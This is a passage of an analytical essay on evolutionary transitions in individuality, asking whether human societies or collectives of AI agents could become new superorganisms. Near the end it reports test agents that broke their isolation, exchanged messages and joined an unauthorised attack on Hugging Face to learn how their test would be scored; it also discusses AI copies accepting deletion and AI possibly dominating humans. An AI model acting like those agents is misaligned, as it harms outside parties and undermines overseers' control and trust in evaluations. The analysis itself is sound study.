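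His conclusion also leaves room for the broader idea of a major evolutionary transition. Human history includes many-layered organisation, division of labour and changes with enormous effects, and he thinks evolutionary theory may help explain them if researchers adapt it to culture. Groups may have an interest in growing even if they have none in reproducing, and models of how interests align could show when people build larger groups. He also suggests studying military inventions, ecological change and schismogenesis, a term the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow use for neighbouring peoples deliberately rejecting one another's customs. Schismogenesis could make groups more distinct without selection between them.

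### Halted, or never begun

Writers disagree about whether the human transition is over. Waring and Wood cite one proposal that humans completed a transition about 2 million years ago, when their brains began to grow, and another that farming left them partway through one. Stearns wonders whether the transition has stalled, and Carmel thinks it has never paused. These writers use different tests, so a word like "stalled" means little until someone says what evidence would count against it.

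On McShea's scale of minor transitions, human societies are on the first step with the alga *Gonium*, two steps below *Volvox*. However, McShea sets aside the possibility of an incomplete human transition and compares people only with species that have finished one.

Human societies' position on the scale cannot show whether they have stalled there. *Gonium* is a living species that does well in fresh water, and nobody says it has stalled on the way to becoming *Volvox*, even though biologists expect some of these simpler algae to resemble forms that existed before *Volvox* evolved. A single gene makes *Chlamydomonas* form groups, which suggests that the first step may be fairly easy, but taking it does not commit a species to the next.

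To show that a transition began and was then stopped by some obstacle, researchers would need evidence of a period when human groups reproduced as units and differed from one another more than they did later. They would also look for signs that traits that left individuals with fewer offspring but helped their groups to multiply weakened once the obstacle appeared. If the transition never began, they should find no such turning point, and the benefits of cooperation to individuals should explain people's social dispositions throughout.

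Stearns suggests that farming was the turning point. Geneticists could test this with ancient DNA by estimating how closely people buried together were related before and after farming reached a region. One reason to doubt it already is that most members of living forager bands are not close relatives. If there was a turning point, it may have come much earlier, when communities as closed as those of chimpanzees began to exchange members and ideas freely. Davison and Michod's comparison is consistent with this, since they describe the boundaries of chimpanzee culture as relatively discrete and those of human culture as needing clarification.

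Other researchers have suggested measuring the transition by how closely people's genes match their culture. Waring and Wood expect this match to start near zero, peak when genes and culture reinforce each other, and return to zero at the end. A halted transition might leave it fixed at an intermediate value. A low value today would fit equally well with a transition that never began and one that had nearly finished, so researchers would need measurements over time.

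McShea also lists evidence that the sceptics lack, including counts of how often human societies reproduce and how often they merely grow, and equivalent figures for organisms that completed a transition. He leaves two conclusions open, one of which is that selection on societies is too weak to take humans much further towards a transition. That conclusion would be wrong if societies began to found many others like themselves, or if people became able to do only the kind of work they were born or raised to do.

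### The prediction of tighter control

Carmel has proposed a test based on how much societies control their members. A newly formed whole has little control over its parts, and he argues that gaining more brings strong advantages. Societies should therefore regulate their members more and more as the human transition proceeds. He expects control to fall only suddenly, after a conquest, an internal split or a natural disaster.

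Nejad Kourki points out that the idea has a long history. Herbert Spencer and the anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan also held that progress towards larger and more organised societies reduced individual freedom. He cites Graeber and Wengrow against this view. They argue that early cities in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine were complex without much control from above. If they are right, large numbers and specialisation do not make central control inevitable.

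Carmel can reasonably answer that these cities come near the start of his sequence, when he predicts little control. Later and larger societies are a better test. In the nineteenth century many European states abolished serfdom, and over a longer period many also stopped punishing people for their religion. Most of these changes were gradual, and few followed a collapse. The same states also began to tax more heavily, keep records on everyone and make children attend school. To say whether control rose or fell overall, Carmel would need a way to weigh the limits on a serf's movement against a modern citizen's duty to file a tax return.

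Even a clear rise in control would be weak evidence of a transition. Telephones, computers and professional police make it cheaper for governments to supervise people, and governments would probably use them for this whether or not societies were becoming organisms.

Nejad Kourki also worries that if people believe losing their autonomy is a natural result of living in a complex society, they may stop resisting it, and rulers may use the theory to justify what they already want to do. Control would then increase partly because people expected it to, and researchers could mistake the result for confirmation. He does not claim that the prediction is false, but he argues that this danger is a reason to demand unusually good evidence before accepting it. In the University of Maine release, Waring and Wood similarly warn against treating cultural evolution as progress or as inevitable.

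## Collectives of AI agents as a test of the analogy

The members of a human society differ genetically, and nearly all of them can have children. Neither is true of copies of a computer program. An AI company can start thousands of copies of one language model, a program that learned to write and reason from a huge amount of text. The copies can work together as agents, planning and taking actions as well as answering questions. Several writers think that such groups, or combinations of AI and people, could complete the transition that human societies have not.

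### Workers who accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made the case for copies before today's language models existed. He considers whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

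Shulman's argument is mainly economic. An owner could save an emulation's state when it was rested and alert, run a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Owners could also try out training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest. Emulations that wanted to go on living would resist deletion, while members of a superorganism would accept it. In an open market, owners would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of the hardware, and the more productive groups could then outbid everyone else for computing power.

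Deletion would also keep the group united. Copies start with the same loyalties, but different experiences would gradually change those loyalties. Replacing each worker after a short time with a fresh copy of the same saved state would keep the group's aims fixed, and human societies have nothing like this arrangement. Shulman does not make the comparison, but the saved state resembles a germ line, since all later members descend from it, and the working copies resemble skin cells, which leave no lasting descendants.

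Shulman's conclusion requires that emulations be possible and that some of them either regard a copy's survival as equivalent to their own or hold values they would die for. It also requires unchecked competition, because a global authority could regulate copying. Without such an authority, he expects superorganisms to predominate, partly because they would be formidable in war. A power that lost 90 per cent of its members in destroying a rival could replace them from saved copies.

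In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. He also thinks that copies working on different tasks learn different things, which may be impossible to merge into one mind, so a group that keeps resetting its copies to a single saved state gives up much of its capacity to improve. Contracts could provide many of the same benefits, since an emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy's life would end when it could no longer pay its way. Hanson accepts that teams of copies trained for the same job would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

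### One decision-maker for the world

Shulman thought superorganisms would make it easier to create a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom considers it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one, citing a historical trend from bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nations to international bodies. He expects surveillance and AI to help, while cryptography might make some kinds harder to form.

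This claim is about who makes decisions, so it could be true without any transition in individuality. A singleton would have no rivals of its own kind, so selection could not act on it as one unit among others. Carmel's global network has the same problem. Bostrom treats the lack of rivals as a danger, because competitors can overtake a badly run state or give it a model to copy, and a bad singleton would have no competitors. The historical trend gives his forecast modest support, since it comes from only one planet and many large empires have broken up.

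### People and AI as a composite

The biologists who have written about AI since 2023 treat reproduction as central, as the sceptics do. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, thinks it highly improbable that human societies will become something like beehives. But he can easily imagine an egalitarian transition, in which people and AI devices join as mitochondria and their hosts once did.

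He explains this by ecological scaffolding, in which an outside structure can make groups reproduce before they can do so themselves. He reports an experiment by Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell, who filled 60 small wells with mixtures of two bacterial strains, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each of the others, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, both strains persisted. Selection between communities had overcome selection within them, although the communities reproduced only because the experimenters moved the samples.

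Rainey argues that a society could do the same for people and machines by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the algorithms on their devices to their child's. Children would then inherit the pairing with AI as well as their parents' genes. If some pairings led to more surviving children than others, selection would act on the pair. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing dependence on AI could lead to such a union. They think the outcome depends on how societies govern AI, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*.

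Rainey has since developed the idea in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). In an autogenic transition, a lineage would make a new component itself and then begin to inherit it. He compares three arrangements. In the first, people retrain and update an AI system that never reproduces. He calls this "persistence without descent" and says that today's language models broadly fit it. Such systems may influence which people have children, but no human–AI unit reproduces. In the second, AI systems reproduce independently and form partnerships with people. In the third, parents pass AI on to their children, as in the 2023 proposal, and he considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Rainey's 2025 preprint concludes more generally that persistence can support a transition, but completing one requires reproduction.

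The condition on inheritance is hard to meet, because human generations are long and people change their software often. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fifth of users switch to an unrelated AI system each year. After 25 years, only 0.4 per cent would still have the original system or its direct successors to pass on. Rainey's scheme therefore needs a rule that overrides people's choices. He also suggests that AI could enable businesses to reproduce. At present, businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily leave descendants. If AI systems stored a firm's routines and knowledge in a form that owners could copy, successful firms might found others that closely resembled them. This idea directly answers Nejad Kourki's objection to human societies, but it remains a conjecture.

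Rainey warns that people might not control the resulting whole. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and came under the control of the nucleus. An AI component might likewise come to regulate the whole, even though people made the AI.

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, raises a different possibility, that AI systems could themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without that control. In a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry, whose 1995 book with Maynard Smith established the subject, warned that such AI might "replace or at least dominate humans" in a new major transition.

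Replacement is not a transition in individuality, since one population can displace another without either becoming part of a larger whole. The warning makes more sense under the other 1995 criterion, a change in how evolving things store and transmit information. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how close it is. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that uncertainty about a grave and irreversible harm is no reason to delay precautions. That is a good reason to take precautions, but it does not show that uncontrolled evolution has begun.

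### What would count as the individual

Sceptics of a human transition developed their criteria for organisms and human societies. Applying these criteria to a population of copies of one AI model extrapolates from their work, and the answers depend on what one counts.

A model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training. A running copy, or instance, combines the weights with its instructions and whatever it has seen or written so far. A team is a set of instances working on linked tasks. Developers copy the weights onto many machines, but this is closer to printing more copies of a book than to an organism having offspring. An instance usually leaves behind only its output and any notes it has saved, and a team may dissolve when its task is done.

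Price's equation shows why the number of copies matters so little. Identical copies do not differ in any trait that their weights fix, so both terms of the equation are zero for such a trait. The trait's average would stay the same even if a developer ran one copy a million times and another only once.

Having clones as members removes selection within groups but is not enough for group adaptation, though a proponent might argue that it meets all of Gardner and Grafen's conditions. For selection to adapt the groups, they must also differ from one another and leave unequal numbers of daughter groups. Instructions and notes could provide the differences, since two teams with the same weights may organise themselves quite differently.

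A developer's control also does not by itself rule out evolution, since cows evolve even though farmers decide which ones breed. Suppose a developer ran 60 teams, kept the 30 that worked best and made two copies of each, including their roles and shared notes. The teams would then reproduce in the way the bacterial communities did in Rogers and McConnell's experiment. Much of the variation might be deliberate rather than blind, which was one of Pinker's objections to selection among empires. Even so, the teams would meet the requirement for group reproduction better than most human societies do. Merely running the same model on more tasks would not be group reproduction.

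McShea's other signs are mostly absent too. One copy can write software while another with the same weights answers letters, and they could swap roles by swapping instructions, which is more like changing jobs than belonging to a caste. A specialised model that had lost the ability to do anything outside its team would be a closer match for an ant worker or a liver cell.

### Why copies are not kin

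It is tempting to say that two copies of a model have a relatedness of 1 and should therefore cooperate as closely as the cells of a body. Hamilton's *r*, however, compares the recipient with the rest of the population:

*r* = (*p*<sub>R</sub> − *p̄*) / (1 − *p̄*),

where *p*<sub>R</sub> is the chance that the recipient of help carries the helper's trait and *p̄* is the trait's frequency in the whole population. If everyone is a copy of the same model, both are 1, and the formula gives 0/0. Relatedness then has no value, because nobody is more likely than anyone else to carry the trait.

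If two models each make up half the population and copies help only their own kind, *r* is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), which is 1. This statistical association is real, and it would predict which model became more common if helping led to more copies. In practice, managers and customers decide how many copies of each model run, so helping increases a model's numbers only if they reward it.

Even then, we could not infer a copy's present aims from the formula. Relatives help one another because selection favoured animals that did so. A language model's dispositions come from training, which adjusts its weights to produce outputs the developer rewards. Two copies of a chess program with identical code still play to beat each other, because the developer built each to win. Models with quite different weights can cooperate fully if their developers trained them to. Similarly, identical human twins have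 an *r* close to 1 but compete for jobs and partners like other siblings, because human dispositions evolved in families where identical twins were rare.

Copies do have another kind of advantage, because two copies given exactly the same input and no randomness will make the same choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, they will either both cooperate or both defect, so neither can exploit the other. A copy that understood this would have a reason to cooperate that does not depend on kinship. The advantage shrinks once the copies have different instructions and experiences, as members of a working team nearly always do. Shulman's regular resets would limit the differences in experience but not in instructions.

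### Games between agents

Experiments with language models support the view that identical weights do not guarantee cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave models a version of the public goods game. Each player had 100 points and could either keep them or put them all into a pool, which was doubled and divided equally. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, contributed 96 per cent of the time, while the reasoning model o1 contributed 20 per cent. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning agents earned less in total. Four copies playing as perfect kin would all contribute, because each would lose 50 points while the others gained 150 between them, but the reasoning agents played more like the selfish players in economics textbooks.

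Reputation can support cooperation among copies, but the result depends on the model. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024). Twelve copies of one model took turns giving away part of their resources, and the recipient received double what the donor gave up. Donors had some information about how the recipient had treated others. After each generation, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after seeing those of the survivors. Over ten generations, populations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached higher average scores than those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored higher than those of GPT-4o. Letting agents give up resources to punish others raised scores further only in the Claude populations. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

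The model weights never changed in this experiment. The agents inherited written advice, so the process was cultural evolution within a group, with the researchers controlling reproduction. The design included no competition between groups, so it cannot show whether the populations themselves could evolve.

Agents also develop shared conventions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied populations of 24 to 200 copies. They paired the copies at random, asked each to pick a name from the same list, and rewarded them for matching and penalised them for failing to match. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds and did not know they belonged to a larger population. The populations still settled on a single name, sometimes with a strong collective preference that individual agents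 did not have. A committed minority could overturn the convention. However, matching benefits both players, so the experiment shows coordination but not sacrifice.

These were small populations playing artificial games, and AI companies have since replaced the models with much more capable ones. Evidence of cooperation on a larger scale comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on computer-security tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, which assessed the episode at OpenAI's invitation, reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main motive seems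 to have been to learn how the test would score them, not to steal the answers.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others, which looks like altruism. But METR found that some of the agents who took these risks believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have had little to lose. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they shared an interest in finding a way to pass. OpenAI had launched agents built on several models, so those who cooperated were not necessarily copies of one another. The activity faded after many of the runs ended, and the group left no daughter group.

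### Two predictions without a precedent

One could predict from the human case that collectives of AI agents will stall partway through a transition, as human societies supposedly have. This assumes that human societies began a transition and that something stopped them, which would require evidence of a turning point. The factors usually blamed for the stall, such as migration between groups and members' interest in having their own children, also have no clear equivalent in a team of agents. Agents may still fail to form larger wholes for reasons like those Hanson gives, such as the difficulty of keeping their values alike, but human history would not be evidence of that.

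The opposite prediction is that copies will finish the transition because they lack human conflicts. But low conflict is only one of West and colleagues' two conditions, and social aphids meet it without their colonies counting as new individuals. Conflict between agents may not be low, either. If a company assigned one copy to negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller, their aims would clash however similar their weights were.

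If humans never began a transition, neither prediction has a human precedent. The older transitions remain possible models, but their parts came to depend on the whole over long periods of selection. Shulman's argument holds up better because it relies on economic advantage and specific features of software, not on the assumption that human societies are unfinished organisms. Its weak point for today's models is the software's willingness to accept deletion. Shulman derived this from human values and competition, but in a language model it would depend on training.

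### Conditions to check

Transition theory can still help researchers ask useful questions about AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to add an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing checks, because the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios is hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. They would assess the system around a model as well as the model. The table similarly applies the sceptics' criteria to groups of agents. Its entries are inferences from how developers commonly run copies of a model.

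| Condition | Copies of one model today | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Groups leave daughter groups | People usually set up each team | Someone copies whole teams, or teams start new ones |
| Groups differ, and daughters inherit the differences | Weights are the same, and notes often disappear | New teams receive the lasting records of earlier ones |
| Success determines which groups multiply | Developers and customers decide | Teams earn money or computing power and spend it on more teams |
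| Members depend on the group | A copy can usually work alone | Developers train models that function only within one team |
| Conflict within the group is negligible | It depends on training and tasks | Training rewards copies only for the team's results |

The first three rows describe selection between groups, and they matter more than the last two for whether teams could acquire adaptations nobody designed. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Counting how often teams start other teams without human approval would show whether that control was weakening.

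A group of agents could score low on these conditions and still be dangerous. A way to communicate and a common problem were enough for about 700 of the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work together on something nobody had authorised, even though they had no daughter groups and no long history of selection as a group.
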